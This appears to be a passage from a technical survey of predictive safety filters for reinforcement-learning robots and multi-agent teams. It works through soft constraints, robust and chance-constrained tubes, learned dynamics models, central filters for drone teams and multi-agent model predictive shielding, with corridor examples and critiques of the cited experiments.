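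The fallback also allows a looser terminal set T. The system may leave T after entering it, as long as some controller keeps it in C forever from the time it enters. Wabersich and Zeilinger used such a set for a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without passing −60° or 185°. Their set contains angles within 30° of hanging straight down, at speeds of up to 30° per second, and its controller applies no torque. A pendulum moving outwards at 30° leaves the set immediately but swings back long before it reaches −60°. The shifted-plan proof fails in this case, so the filter relies on the stored plan. The learner got the pendulum upright after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of experience, with no violations, while the same learner without the filter broke the limits. This shows that the mechanism works on one simulated pendulum, but it is little evidence of how well it would work for teams.

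According to Hess and colleagues, safety standards for automated systems similarly require a controlled fallback manoeuvre when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for.

A stored plan does not help after an unexpected push, because the team is no longer on the planned trajectory. Soft constraints let the filter return an action even if no plan satisfies the original constraints. They replace g(s(i)) ≥ 0 with g(s(i)) ≥ −ξ(i), where the slack ξ(i) ≥ 0 is the size of the violation the filter tolerates at that step. The limits on the actions stay hard because the robots cannot physically exceed them. The filter first finds the smallest total slack for which a plan exists, then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that needs no more than that total. If a plan without violations exists, the slack is zero and the filter returns the same action as it would with hard constraints.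 For the robots 4 m apart at 2 m/s, the soft filter brakes fully and they stop just as they touch.

Schoellig and colleagues describe a single-stage alternative that adds a slack penalty to the objective. In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraints whenever they can be met.

Softening alone doesn't guarantee that the team returns to safety. If the plan contains a violation three steps ahead, the shifted plan contains the same violation two steps ahead, and nothing forces the total slack to decrease. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) fix this in *Predictive control barrier functions* by making the rules stricter for later steps of the plan. When a planned state moves one step closer, its rule becomes slightly looser, so its slack shrinks. They combine this with a terminal function that the system can always decrease outside the terminal set.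 They prove that the state then returns from a region larger than X_N to a set in which the hard constraints hold. That set is a little smaller than X_N because of the stricter rules. The result is useful if the 1 m rule includes a buffer, because the team can recover from a gap of 0.8 m but not from a crash.

### Why a longer horizon certifies more states

The terminal controller can extend any N-step plan to N + 1 steps by adding one action at the end. Every state in X_N is therefore also in X_{N+1}, so a longer horizon can enlarge the certified set but cannot shrink it.

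Requiring every plan to end with both robots at rest limits their speed in the corridor. After the first step, a robot has N − 1 half-second steps left, in which it can lose at most (N − 1)/2 m/s. With three steps, neither robot may be faster than 1 m/s after the first step, even if the other is 100 m away, so robots at 1.5 m/s would have to brake at once. With five steps, they may reach 2 m/s, and the filter doesn't interfere until the gap between them matters.

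Longer plans let the filter certify more states but take longer to compute. With five robots, two inputs each and a 20-step horizon, the solver must choose 200 numbers at every time step. A larger terminal set also lets the filter certify more states, and Wabersich and Zeilinger show how to grow one in the linear case. Each time the filter finds a plan, they add the planned states and all their weighted averages to the set. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, the terminal set covered a large part of the state space after 115 steps. This method only works for convex problems. For example, two robots on an open floor may be safe both before and after swapping places, but the average of the two arrangements puts them in the same spot.

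### Corrections that come too late

After the filter reduces the corridor robots' acceleration to 0.41 m/s², both robots are on the boundary of X_N. If the policies propose +1 m/s² again, the filter has to return −1 m/s². The correction jumps from 0.59 to 2 m/s² per robot in half a second because the objective includes only the current step.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add the corrections for the next M steps to the objective, simulating what the policy would propose at each step. With M = 2 and equal weights, the corridor filter avoids the jolt by starting to brake earlier, at about 0.34 m/s² straight away, and plans almost no braking for the following step.

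Late corrections can also cause chattering, in which the policy repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a small drone that was commanded to fly 1.5 m to either side while a constraint limited it to 0.75 m. Near the limit, the drone oscillated by an average of 16.3 cm with the one-step objective and 3.6 cm with the longer objective (M = 10). The filter intervened more often with the longer objective, in 194 of 497 steps instead of 76, but its largest correction was about a third smaller. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the longer objective took 60% longer to solve.

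Rapid switching can cause discomfort, and it can also take a machine outside the range in which its model is accurate. The longer objective is awkward for a team, however, because the filter must run every policy on predicted observations. For the wheeled robots of Dawood and colleagues, that would mean predicting 40 laser readings per robot.

### How the filter differs from other safety mechanisms

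A model predictive controller that performs the task itself solves nearly the same problem, with the same constraints and the same proof, but its objective measures progress on the task instead of closeness to a proposed action. The designer must therefore express the task in terms of the model, and the horizon must be long enough to include the benefit of an action. A filter's horizon only needs to reach a safe stop. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that keeping a system safe is in general easier than controlling it well. However, the filter does not pursue the task itself. If both policies keep proposing to move forward after the corridor robots have stopped 1 m apart, the filter returns zero acceleration forever, and the robots are deadlocked.

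A control barrier function moves the work from the moment of decision to the design stage. For the corridor, a suitable function is the distance left over if both robots brake fully:

b(s) = gap − 1 − v₁²/2 − v₂²/2

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds. At the start, b is 5.5 − 1 − 2.25 = 2.25 m. The filter then needs only one condition on the next state, for example that b keep at least half its current value. Repeating the earlier calculation with this condition gives (a₁ + 3.5)² + (a₂ + 3.5)² ≤ 21.5, so both robots brake at 0.22 m/s². If b only has to stay non-negative, both accelerate at 0.41 m/s², as before. The barrier filter doesn't have to compute a plan, but b must be found in advance. The two methods are related. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the smallest total slack in their recovery method is itself a control barrier function if the weight on the terminal term is large enough.

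Shields come from reinforcement learning. In the classic form, a designer describes the world as a finite number of states, computes in advance which actions are safe in each, and blocks the rest. The result is exact for the finite model, but five robots on a grid of 100 cells have about 10 billion joint positions. The guarantee also carries over to real robots only if the grid accounts for their motion between cells. In many finite action sets, no action is naturally "closest" to the blocked one, so the shield needs another rule for choosing a replacement. Model predictive shielding needs no grid. If its check fails, it switches the team to the backup policy rather than searching for a small correction.

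A penalty in the reward can change what the policies propose after more training, but unlike the filter, it doesn't alter the action they are about to take.

The methods give quite different answers when both corridor robots propose +1 m/s²:

| Mechanism | Executed acceleration of each robot (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Reward penalty | +1.00 |
| Predictive filter, current step only | +0.41 |
| Barrier function that keeps half its value | −0.22 |
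| Predictive filter, two steps in the objective | −0.34 |
| Model predictive shielding with full braking | −1.00 |

Every option except the penalty keeps the robots at least 1 m apart. The current-step filter stays closest to the proposed action now but requires the hardest braking one step later.

### When a policy proposes several manoeuvres

The filter described so far stays as close as possible to a single proposed action. Many learned policies produce several candidates with probabilities, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Averaging them may lead straight into the obstacle. If the filter uses only the most likely candidate, it may stay as close as possible to a manoeuvre that can no longer succeed.

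Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, measure closeness to all the candidates at once. They treat each manoeuvre m as a bell-shaped probability density pₘ(x) over whole paths x, centred on the path the policy would take, with a weight αₘ. The filter looks for the path that obeys the constraints and minimises

−log [α₁p₁(x) + … + α_M p_M(x)]

where M is now the number of manoeuvres. Jun and Joa derive this from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, by treating the filter's output as a distribution that shrinks to a single path.

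For example, a policy might give a weight of 0.6 to swerving 2 m right and 0.4 to swerving 2 m left, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A wall prevents the agent from moving more than 0.5 m right. A filter that follows only the most likely manoeuvre would move the agent 0.5 m right. The new filter uses the full mixture, under which 2 m left is about 60 times as likely as 0.5 m right, so it would move the agent left.

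A solver may still miss this. As the path shifts left from the wall, its likelihood falls before it rises, so a solver that starts near the wall can get stuck there. Jun and Joa prove that the best path under the mixture is at least as likely as the best path for any single manoeuvre. This result follows almost directly from adding up non-negative terms. It holds only if the solver finds the best path overall, which they say it may not.

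They tested the filter on a simulated car with four possible parking spots and a separately trained policy for each. One baseline filtered only the most likely manoeuvre. The other filtered all four separately and chose the result with the highest predicted return. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. The table shows how many runs out of 50 reached a parking spot:

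| Layout and horizon | Most likely manoeuvre | Four separate filters | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 1 s | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Wall, 2 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open, 1 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open, 2 s | 50 | 17 | 49 |

None of the filtered cars collided, so the definition of "closest" affected only whether the car made progress. The mixture filter performed best in many settings but not in every setting. In the open layout with a 2 s horizon, its average return was 360, against 382 for the filter that followed the most likely manoeuvre. With four manoeuvres and a 2 s horizon, the mixture filter needed about 80 ms per step, while the separate filters needed 237 to 351 ms. The simulated time step was 100 ms, so only the mixture filter could have run in real time on that computer.

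Jun and Joa also bound how much filtering can reduce the return, but the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 between the filtered and original policies allows a loss of about 1,400 times the largest advantage of any single action. The bound also assumes that the divergence is finite, but it is infinite when the filter always returns one exact action and the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range.

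A more serious limitation is that the filter has no terminal set. Jun and Joa acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility, so they have shown only that no collisions occurred in 100 scenarios with stationary obstacles. They leave terminal sets and moving obstacles to future work.

The experiments involve one car, and a team would add a difficulty. At the doorway that fits one robot, the two useful joint manoeuvres are those in which one robot goes and the other waits. If each robot's policy independently gives equal weight to going and waiting, the mixture has four equally likely combinations. The filter rules out the one in which both go, but the one in which both wait is safe and as likely as either useful one, and the objective doesn't steer the team away from it.

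## Filtering with an uncertain or learned model

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes an exact model, which real robots never have. A guarantee can still hold despite model error if the designer can bound the error and the filter keeps its plans at least that far from every limit. The bound may come from an engineer's worst-case estimate, statistics on recorded data, or a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

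### Tubes around the planned path

For simplicity, suppose each corridor robot now sets its speed directly, up to 2 m/s, and a step lasts 0.5 s. At every step, wheel slip moves each robot up to 0.05 m from its predicted position. A robot that follows a ten-step plan without measuring its position along the way can end up 0.5 m from where the plan predicted.

The filter therefore combines the plan with a feedback rule. At each step, the robot adjusts its planned speed to remove half of its current deviation, so a deviation of e metres becomes at most 0.5e + 0.05 metres. If e is at most 0.1, the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. A robot that starts on its planned path therefore always stays within 0.1 m of it, in a band called the tube.

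The plan must use stricter limits to leave room for the tube, a step called constraint tightening. Each robot may be 0.1 m closer to the other than planned, so the planned gap must be at least 1.2 m. The feedback also needs 0.1 m/s to correct a 0.05 m deviation in half a second, so the plan may use only 1.9 m/s of the robot's 2 m/s.

In general, let z(i) and v(i) be the planned states and actions, K the feedback rule and E the set of possible deviations. The team executes v(0) + K(s − z(0)), and the filter minimises

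‖v(0) + K(s − z(0)) − â‖²

The plan must still follow the model, but the other conditions become stricter:
- z(i) + e ∈ C for every e in E, so the whole tube obeys the rules
- v(i) + Ke ∈ A for every e in E, so the feedback never exceeds the robots' limits
- z(N) lies in a terminal set that is safe under these tighter limits

The planned path follows the model by definition, so the earlier proof applies to it unchanged. The tube accounts for the difference between the planned path and the real one.

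All of this assumes that the slip never exceeds its bound. If it can reach 0.08 m, the deviations grow to 0.16 m and two robots with a planned gap of 1.2 m can come within 0.88 m of each other. A larger bound is safer but wastes space, and with a bound of 0.25 m the robots would have to plan for a gap of 2 m. When each robot runs its own filter, a teammate's movements also count as error, so the tube must cover anything the teammate might do unless the robots agree on limits beforehand.

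### Errors without a largest value

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so no finite tube is certain to contain the error. A chance constraint asks for less. The state must obey the rules with at least probability p at each time step:

Pr(s(k) ∈ C) ≥ p for every k

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) presents a filter for such constraints. The filter replaces the worst-case tube with a probabilistic reachable set, a region that contains the deviation from the planned path with probability at least p at every step, provided the system starts on that path.

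Suppose the corridor robots' slip is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.025 m. With the same feedback rule, the standard deviation of the position error settles at about 0.029 m, so the error is within 0.067 m on 98% of steps. If the designer knows the variance of the slip but not the shape of its distribution, Chebyshev's inequality still gives a valid region, but it is three times as wide, at 0.20 m.

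Wabersich and colleagues treat model error and noise separately, because noise changes at every step while a model error, such as a wrong estimate of braking power, stays the same. From recorded data they compute a set that contains the model error with probability p₁, and build a worst-case tube for that set. They add a second region that contains the effect of noise with probability p₂. The combined region contains the system's state with a probability of at least p₁p₂, so 99% for each gives at least 98% overall. They must also assume that the model error stays bounded in states far outside the limits, because noise could carry the system there.

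Unbounded noise eventually pushes the system out of any tube. The filter therefore starts each new plan at the state the previous plan predicted, so that the old plan, shifted by one step, always remains available. Starting at the measured state could leave the filter without a solution after a large disturbance. After such a disturbance, only the feedback rule brings the system back to its planned path.

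The filter was tested on a simulated car learning to follow a winding path on a narrow road. A linear model and its error bounds, at a probability level of 98%, were estimated from thirty seconds of driving data. The margins reduced the permitted distance from the centre of the road from 1 m to 0.87 m, the largest planned steering angle from 0.7 to 0.64 radians, and the largest planned forward acceleration from 2 to 0.44 m/s². More data made the margins smaller. In the first 30 learning episodes, the filtered car stayed on the road, while the unfiltered learner often left it.

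The 98% guarantee applies to each step separately. Over a 60-step episode, it allows an average of 1.2 steps outside the limits, so every episode could include a violation while the guarantee still holds. A designer who wants 98% for the whole episode can divide the permitted 2% among the 60 steps. For the corridor robots, this widens the region from 0.067 m to about 0.10 m.

Chance constraints can also cover a different source of uncertainty. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, assume an exactly known linear model and treat the policy's own random exploration as the uncertain part. The policy proposes a normal distribution over actions, and the filter returns the closest distribution whose outcomes are safe with probability 1 − ε. For r linear limits, each limit needs a margin of

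Φ⁻¹(1 − ε/r) × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the limited quantity, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If exploration gives a corridor gap a standard deviation of 0.05 m and ε is 0.01, the margin is 0.12 m for one gap. Ten robots in a row have nine gaps, each needing a margin of 0.15 m, so a larger team needs only slightly wider margins. The filter can also reduce the action's randomness near a limit instead of moving its average.

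On a simulated drone with ε = 0.01, this guarantee would allow an average of up to 10,000 unsafe states in a million training steps. Pfrommer and colleagues shrank the safe sets slightly to leave room for recovery and recorded no unsafe states. They report the best five of ten training runs. The filter used the same equations as the simulator, so the experiment does not test whether the method tolerates model error.

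### Neural networks that estimate their own error

Engineers who have no equations for a machine can train a model on its recorded motion. The filter then searches for a plan that the model predicts to be safe, but it may find one in a region where the model has little data and is wrong.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this with a filter called UPSi. It uses five neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the variance of the noise. Where data are scarce, the networks tend to disagree. For each state variable, the filter computes

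noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the networks' predictions)

and averages the results. The average is close to 1 where the networks agree. Every plan must stay where it exceeds a threshold, which was 0.7 for a cart balancing a pole and 0.9 for a drone.

If the standard deviation is 0.02 m for the noise and 0.01 m for the networks' predictions, the ratio is 0.0004 / 0.0005 = 0.8, which would pass the cart's threshold but fail the drone's. Because the measure is relative, a very predictable machine can fail it with the same disagreement between the networks. With noise of only 0.002 m, the ratio would be about 0.04.

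Within the permitted region, the tube covers the noise and the error from linearizing the dynamics around the plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every state the machine can reach, assuming that the networks never underestimate the noise and that their combined prediction has no systematic error wherever they agree. The designer must also know bounds on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics curve. Under further assumptions, Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove that the filter always has a solution. The assumption about systematic error is the hardest to accept, because networks with the same structure and similar training data can agree on a wrong answer, and the filter cannot detect this.

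They checked the tube on a simulated cart with known bounds and a well-trained model, and the tube contained all 100,000 simulated paths. The filter they tested during learning was much simpler. It omitted the feedback rule and the allowance for curved dynamics, and checked agreement only along the planned path. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. For the drone, they set the tube to contain only 40% of the predicted distribution. If the filter used up its stored plan before finding a new one, it executed the policy's proposal unfiltered.

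Even so, the simplified filter worked better than XMPSC, an earlier filter for neural-network ensembles that lacks the agreement check. Over eight runs per task, learners with UPSi broke the constraints less often and earned about the same return as unfiltered ones. The table shows how often each filter failed to find a plan during training and how long UPSi took per step:

| Task | State variables | No plan, UPSi | No plan, XMPSC | UPSi solving time (s) |
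|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 |
| Drone | 12 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 |

A drone's planner typically has about a tenth of a second to compute each plan, so UPSi is at least 100 times too slow for a real drone. It also intervened on 81% to 100% of the drone's steps in evaluation, although many of these corrections may have been tiny.

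### Gaussian processes and a backup controller

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of an action from similar recorded cases, with an error bar that widens where data are scarce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses one in a form of model predictive shielding, to decide when a backup controller should take over. The method surrounds each state in the simulated recovery with an ellipsoid and accepts the proposed action only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the safety constraints and the last one lies in a known safe set.

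The designer must supply the backup controller and its safe set in advance. The proof also requires the error bars to be accurate and the predicted states to be close to normally distributed. Goodall tested the normality condition and found that it broadly held. In the basic obstacle-avoidance task, however, each of the last nine steps of the 20-step forecast failed a skewness test. The deviations were small, but a tolerance such as one in 10,000 depends on the far tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

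The ellipsoids are also too small, because the method bases their size on the number of standard deviations from a normal distribution with one variable. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, an ellipsoid over four variables contains only about 99.2% of the probability, not 99.99%. The margin is still correct for any single linear limit at a single step, but the chance of breaking one of several limits during the forecast is higher than the stated tolerance.

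In all ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents were fully safe by the end of training, over five runs each. In seven of the tasks, they also had the best return, or tied for best, among the fully safe methods. But they committed safety violations early in training, before the model had enough data. On a one-legged hopping robot, the shield overrode the policy at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward.

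Choosing one action for the cart took 0.75 s with a five-step forecast and 6.5 s with a 100-step one. Using ellipsoids is still much faster than checking random samples. A 100-step forecast with 5,000 samples took 116 s, and by a formula that Goodall cites, a tolerance of one in 10,000 would require about 46,000 samples per check.

UPSi and the Gaussian-process shield each protect a single agent, and both would be harder to use with a team. Goodall warns that Gaussian processes can become too demanding above about 20 state variables, and five drones with 12 each have 60. Goodall also leaves obstacles with unknown dynamics as an open problem, and a teammate that is still learning is such an obstacle. A team that keeps its distance also records few close encounters, so its model's uncertainty is highest in the situations where collisions happen. A rule like UPSi's would then keep the robots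 further apart than the safety distance requires.

### DeepSafeMPC, a learned model for several agents

Wang and colleagues applied predictive control with a learned model to multi-agent learning in 2024. Their method, DeepSafeMPC, has three parts:

1. MAPPO, a standard multi-agent policy-gradient method, trains the agents. It adjusts each policy in the direction that raises the return, limits the size of each adjustment, and uses a central critic during training. The trained policies propose a joint action.
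2. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units predicts the next joint state from the current joint state and the joint action. Applied repeatedly, it predicts the whole horizon.
3. Sequential quadratic programming starts from the proposed action and looks for actions with a lower predicted cost. In each round it replaces the problem with a simpler one, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, solves that, and moves towards the solution.

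They tested it on a simulated swimmer and on the ant and HalfCheetah robots that Li and Azizan also used. Two agents again shared control of one robot's joints, so they could not collide with each other. The predictive layer reduced the cost from over 900 to about 600. By the end, the network's error in predicting the next state was at most 0.0015.

Wang and colleagues say that the method can restrict the agents' actions to safe states, but the optimisation problem does not ensure this. They begin by requiring the cost over the horizon to stay below a bound b, but the problem the controller solves omits b and minimises the cost subject only to upper and lower limits on each state variable and action. If b were 500 and the best plan the solver could find had a cost of 600, the controller would carry out that plan without signalling a failure.

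Their convergence proof shows only that, under standard conditions, the solver approaches a local minimum of the predicted cost, which may still be above b. Even the limits on the state variables hold only in the network's predictions. The method also has no terminal set, so nothing guarantees recursive feasibility.

The small prediction error covers only a single step, and errors can accumulate over a longer forecast. If the dynamics enlarge each deviation by 20% per step, errors of 0.0015 add up to about 0.039 after ten steps. The swimmer's speed limit in these tests is 0.049, so an error of that size in its speed would make the forecast nearly useless. The network was also trained on the actions MAPPO chose, while the controller searches for different ones, and no check like UPSi's keeps the controller where the data are good. A second proof shows that the error stays below some constant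 but doesn't give its value, so a designer could not use it to set the width of a tube.

It is also unclear what the fall from 900 to 600 measures, because the paper defines the cost in two ways. The main text defines the cost of a step as the robot's speed, while the appendix defines it as 1 if the speed exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. If the totals count steps over the limit, the robot still broke the limit about 600 times. If they add up speeds, the robot moved about a third more slowly but may still have exceeded the limit. The controller probably minimised speed, because the solver's proof requires a smooth cost and the appendix's version jumps from 0 to 1.

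A cost equal to speed works against the task, since all three tasks mainly reward forward speed. Standing still minimises this cost. Wang and colleagues report rising returns during training, but only for MAPPO without the predictive layer, and give no return with the layer on. If the robot moved a third more slowly in a straight line, it would lose about a third of its reward for speed. A filter that stays close to the proposed action would slow the robot only when it was about to exceed the limit.

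The layer acts only after training, so the agents explore without protection. Wang and colleagues call constraints during training a critical next step, and also plan to model the predictor's uncertainty. Techniques from single-agent filters might fix the remaining problems. The objective could measure the distance to the proposed joint action, and the speed limit could apply to every planned state, with a margin for errors that build up over the horizon. Each plan could end with the robot at rest, provided the robot can stop within the horizon and stay upright.

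## One filter for the whole team

Whether an agent's action is safe often depends on what its neighbours will do. A central computer can account for this because it receives every agent's state and proposed action. It checks the joint action and sends back the actions to execute. If the joint action is unsafe, the computer can replace it with the closest safe one or switch some agents to a backup policy.

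### Policies trained without teammates

Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*, used a central filter to avoid multi-agent learning. They trained a policy for one small drone flying alone to a target among fixed obstacles, which took about nine hours. At deployment, every drone follows such a policy and ignores its teammates, and the filter keeps the drones apart. This avoids non-stationarity, since no teammates are learning at the same time, and a larger team needs no retraining.

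The policy chooses a position to aim for, and a simple tracking controller converts it into a proposed acceleration. Every 0.1 s, the filter looks for accelerations that would keep the whole team safe if each drone held its own for two seconds. Among these, it chooses the set that minimises the weighted sum of all the drones' squared corrections to the proposed accelerations.

Two drones at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, each with safety radius r, must satisfy ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≥ 2r. The filter replaces this non-convex rule with a stricter linear rule. Let z be the unit vector that currently points from drone j to drone i. Throughout the two seconds, the filter requires

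z · (pᵢ − pⱼ) ≥ 2r

The left-hand side is the drones' separation measured along the line that currently joins them. The full distance is never shorter than this, so any plan that satisfies the linear rule also satisfies the original one. With the linear rule, the filter's problem becomes a quadratic program.

The linear rule also excludes some safe plans. Suppose two drones with a safety radius of 0.15 m face each other 1 m apart. They could swap places if each swung half a metre to its right. Halfway through, they would be a metre apart, side by side, but their separation along the original line would be zero, so the filter rejects the plan. The filter recalculates z at every step, which lets drones pass each other gradually if their policies steer sideways. If both policies push straight ahead, the filter only slows the drones along the line between them, and they deadlock.

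Vinod and colleagues ran simulations from 500 random starting arrangements. The drones completed the task in 80.6% of them and deadlocked in the rest, without a collision. The filter's optimization problem always had a solution in these simulations, but the safety proof assumes that a solution exists. They prove only that each constraint can always be satisfied on its own. Several constraints together can still conflict, as they do for a robot caught between two others.

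### Adding noise and terminal sets

*Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues, 2023) presents a second version of the filter, which allows for noise and adds terminal constraints. This filter plans a separate acceleration for each of ten 0.1 s steps. Its objective adds up the corrections over all ten steps, much like the longer objective that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to counter chattering. The policies' future proposals are easy to simulate here because each policy observes only its own drone's motion, its target and the fixed obstacles.

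The filter limits the probability β that a given pair collides at a given step. For normally distributed errors, the linear rule gains the same kind of margin as in the filter of Pfrommer and colleagues:

z · (p̄ᵢ − p̄ⱼ) ≥ 2r + Φ⁻¹(1 − β) × σ

Here p̄ᵢ and p̄ⱼ are the predicted average positions, and σ is the standard deviation of the pair's separation along z. In the tests, each pair had a risk budget of 1% per plan, or 0.1% per step, which makes the margin 3.09σ. If each drone's measured position has a standard deviation of 1 cm and every step adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, σ is 2 cm after one step and 4.7 cm after ten, so the margin grows from 6 to 14 cm.

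This 1% budget applies to each pair separately. Six drones form 15 pairs, so the chance that some pair collides during a one-second plan could be as high as 15%. Splitting a 1% budget for the whole team across all pairs and steps would widen the margin to only about 3.8σ.

For the terminal constraints, Safaoui and colleagues calculate the relative positions and speeds from which two drones cannot avoid a collision. They enclose these states in an ellipsoid and require each pair's relative state to be outside it at the end of the plan with a probability of at least 90%. All the drones are identical, so the same ellipsoid works for every pair. Similar constraints apply to the obstacles and the edges of the workspace.

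These constraints make it more likely that the filter will find a plan at the next step, but they do not guarantee it. The calculation ignores noise beyond the end of the plan, an approximation that Safaoui and colleagues expect to matter little if the plan is long enough. It also considers the drones only in pairs, and they do not show that all the pairs could carry out their escapes at the same time.

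For each planned step, the filter takes the linear rule's z from the positions the policies would reach by then, and these predictions change every 0.1 s. The old plan, shifted by one step, may therefore break the new constraints even if nothing has disturbed the drones. The policies also ignore each other, so their predicted paths can cross. If this happened with two robots meeting in a corridor, z would flip and the filter would require them to have swapped places, which is impossible. On an open floor, z usually turns more gradually and can guide the drones around each other.

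### Flights and simulations

The tests of both versions used six Crazyflie drones, each about 9 cm across, in a 3 by 3 m area. They all flew at the same height, so they could not avoid each other by climbing. In the 2022 flights, the drones reached their targets in 27.1 s with the learned policies and in 60 s when a simple controller steered each drone straight towards its target. In the 2023 flights, every pair of drones kept a positive clearance, whether the filter corrected learned policies or the simple controller. With the simple controller, however, one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles. The terminal sets for these flights assumed speeds of at most 0.2 m/s, so the drones had little momentum to lose.

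Safaoui and colleagues also compared the filter with a predictive controller that performs the task itself, in 100 simulations of each method. The drones had to stay 0.2 m apart, and the gaps in the table are medians over the completed runs:

| Method | Terminal constraints | Runs completed | Smallest gap between drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policies and filter | Yes | 99% | 0.32 m |
| Learned policies and filter | No | 92% | 0.27 m |
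| Predictive controller alone | Yes | 0% | n/a |
| Predictive controller alone | No | 55% | 0.23 m |

The failures include both collisions and numerical problems in the solver, so the 99% figure doesn't measure safety alone. With the filter, terminal constraints cut the median completion time by about a quarter, although one might expect them to slow the drones down. This may be because the drones kept further apart.

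The comparison with the predictive controller is less informative. With terminal constraints, that controller failed in every run at the tenth step. Safaoui and colleagues suggest that the simple controller's predicted path, which supplied the directions z in these runs, was a poor basis for the linear rule. The choice of z may therefore have contributed to the low scores as much as the lack of learning did. When the predictive controller succeeded without terminal constraints, its median time was 36% shorter than that of the learned policies with the full filter.

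### More agents, many more pairs

A team of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the filter needs a collision constraint for each pair at each planned step. Doubling the team doubles the number of accelerations to choose but roughly quadruples the number of pairwise constraints: 6 drones have 15 pairs, 12 have 66 and 24 have 276. Over ten steps, the filter for 24 drones must choose 480 acceleration values subject to 2,760 pairwise constraints. A designer can leave out pairs that are too far apart to collide before they could stop, which helps only when the agents are spread out.

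With six drones, setting up and solving the problem took 0.05 s on average and always less than 0.06 s, within the 0.1 s available. Safaoui and colleagues report only a modest increase in solving time from 2 to 24 simulated drones. But for that test they reduced the drones' radius from 10 cm to 1 cm and the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of ten. The drones were probably seldom in each other's way, so the result is weak evidence of how long solving takes in crowded flight.

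A later test was much less favourable. Rosetti, Pichierri and colleagues (2026), in *MROPE*, adapted the central filter as a baseline for their own method, which runs a separate filter for each drone. The central filter met the 142 ms deadline with four drones but needed nearly 400 ms with eight. It also chattered, and even with four drones the team's average tracking error was about 50 cm, compared with about 10 cm with the separate filters.

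Eight drones have only 28 pairs, so the number of pairs alone cannot explain the slow solving. The main simulation in *MROPE* used a 35-step horizon instead of ten, and the two groups used different solvers. Rosetti and colleagues tested only three team sizes, too few to establish the exponential growth they describe. A filter that looks one step ahead takes far less time to run. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 ms for 20 agents with a joint barrier-function filter.

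Safaoui and colleagues acknowledge that a central filter needs more communication and computation than a decentralised one. They propose the central filter for settings that already have a coordinator, such as air traffic control.

### Switching only the agents that need it

A quadratic program needs a linear or linearized model of the robots. Switching to a backup policy needs only a simulator, so it also works for robots with complicated motion, such as those that steer like cars. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) developed this method, called model predictive shielding, for a single robot.

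If a designer treats a team as one large robot, this shield makes every robot brake as soon as any one of them is in trouble. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) avoid this in *MAMPS*, short for multi-agent model predictive shielding. At every time step, their algorithm goes through the following procedure:

1. Assign every agent to its learned policy.
2. Simulate one step in which each agent follows the policy it is assigned to.
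3. From the resulting state, simulate all the agents following the backup policy for up to 120 steps. An agent passes if it comes to rest before it gets too close to an obstacle or another agent.
4. If every agent passes, execute the joint action simulated in line 2 and stop.
5. Otherwise, assign the agents that failed to the backup policy. If all of them were on it already, assign every agent to it. Go back to line 2.

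The backup policy brakes as hard as possible and then stays at rest. In the experiments, 120 steps lasted 3 s, about the time a robot needed to stop from its top speed. A robot that has already stopped still passes the check if another robot later runs into it, but the moving robot fails, so the algorithm rejects the joint action.

The algorithm repeats the check because one robot's braking can endanger another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots. The middle robot is about to hit an obstacle and has to brake. The right robot would then collide with it, so the right robot has to brake too. The left robot can keep following its learned policy.

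The same thing can happen in a corridor where robots brake at 1 m/s², must stay 1 m apart and choose a new action every 0.5 s. Suppose robot A is driving at 2 m/s and has 2.5 m left to stop. Robot B follows 1.5 m behind at the same speed, and robot C is far away. All three policies propose to hold speed.

- In the first check, A and B would each travel 1 m during the step and 2 m while braking. A has only 2.5 m, so it fails. B would stay 1.5 m behind A, so it passes.
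- In the second check, A brakes at once and needs only 2 m. B still travels 3 m, which would reduce the gap to 0.5 m, so B has to switch as well.
- In the third check, A and B both brake at once and stop 1.5 m apart. Every robot passes, and C keeps its learned policy.

### Why the search ends safely

After each failed check, the algorithm moves at least one more agent to the backup policy, and it never moves one back during the same time step. A team of n agents therefore needs at most n + 1 checks. For ten agents that is 11 checks, whereas trying every combination of policies could take 1,024.

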